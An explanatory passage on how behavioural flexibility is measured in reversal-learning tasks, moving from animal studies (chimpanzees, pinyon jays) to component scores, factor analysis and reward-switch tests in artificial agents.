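Some researchers conclude that "flexibility" is too vague a term. *Chimpanzees' behavioral flexibility, social tolerance, and use of tool-composites* accepts that there is some justification for calling the concept ill-defined, and notes that different methods may measure distinct capacities. Even within reversal learning, according to Lea and colleagues, some researchers measure how quickly an animal learns a reversal, while others prefer to measure its ability to learn the rules of a whole series. The two measures can give different results. In an experiment that McCune and colleagues cite, pinyon jays made fewer errors over a series of reversals than two related species, but all three improved in much the same way.

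To recover from a switch, an agent must at least detect the change, suppress the old choice, explore the alternatives and re-evaluate them. A single total, such as the number of errors, doesn't show which of these went wrong. Suppose two agents each make six errors after the reward moves from dogs to boats. One picks dogs six times, so it has either missed the change or failed to drop its old choice. The other picks a dog once and then chairs five times, so it has dropped the old choice but is exploring badly.

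Defenders of the task can reply that this is a reason to report more than one score. If a light announces the switch and the first agent still picks dogs, the cause is probably not a failure to detect the switch. If the experimenter then removes the dogs, leaving only boats and chairs, the agent no longer has an old choice to suppress, so any remaining delay must have another cause. Choices among previously unrewarded categories measure exploration, and tests with unseen examples show whether new values generalize across a category.

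The reply is good, but it depends on measuring each part reliably. A session that gives a usable total may contain too few informative trials for four separate scores, as the figures for perseveration suggest. Akbari Gharalari and colleagues recommend giving people several tests that draw on the same ability, then using statistics to extract what the tests have in common. When Kraft and colleagues tried this with their three tests, errors after unsignalled switches did not share a common factor with the slowing measures. In a later, unplanned analysis, those errors did share a factor with some of the other error measures, but only moderately (a loading of 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match).

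### Reward switches and other changes in artificial agents

An experimenter can build an artificial agent that has one part of adaptability and lacks the rest. Successor features, for example, help an agent adjust to new rewards but not to new dynamics, so an agent that does well when rewards switch may still do poorly when the dynamics change.

Among the agents researchers build, those that adapt well when familiar payoffs return could still be the ones that adapt well to new payoffs. To find out, researchers would have to score many different agents on both kinds of change and compare the rankings. *Forager* offers only a partial comparison. Memory helped more when two familiar sets of payoffs alternated than when new species kept appearing, but the two worlds also differed in other ways.

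Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because a more capable agent may do better on every task, even when nothing changes. Researchers would need a version of each test without changes to separate recovery from general competence. They would also need to train each agent from several random starting points, which is the nearest equivalent to testing a person twice. The agent's learning rate and other settings would have to stay the same in both tests.
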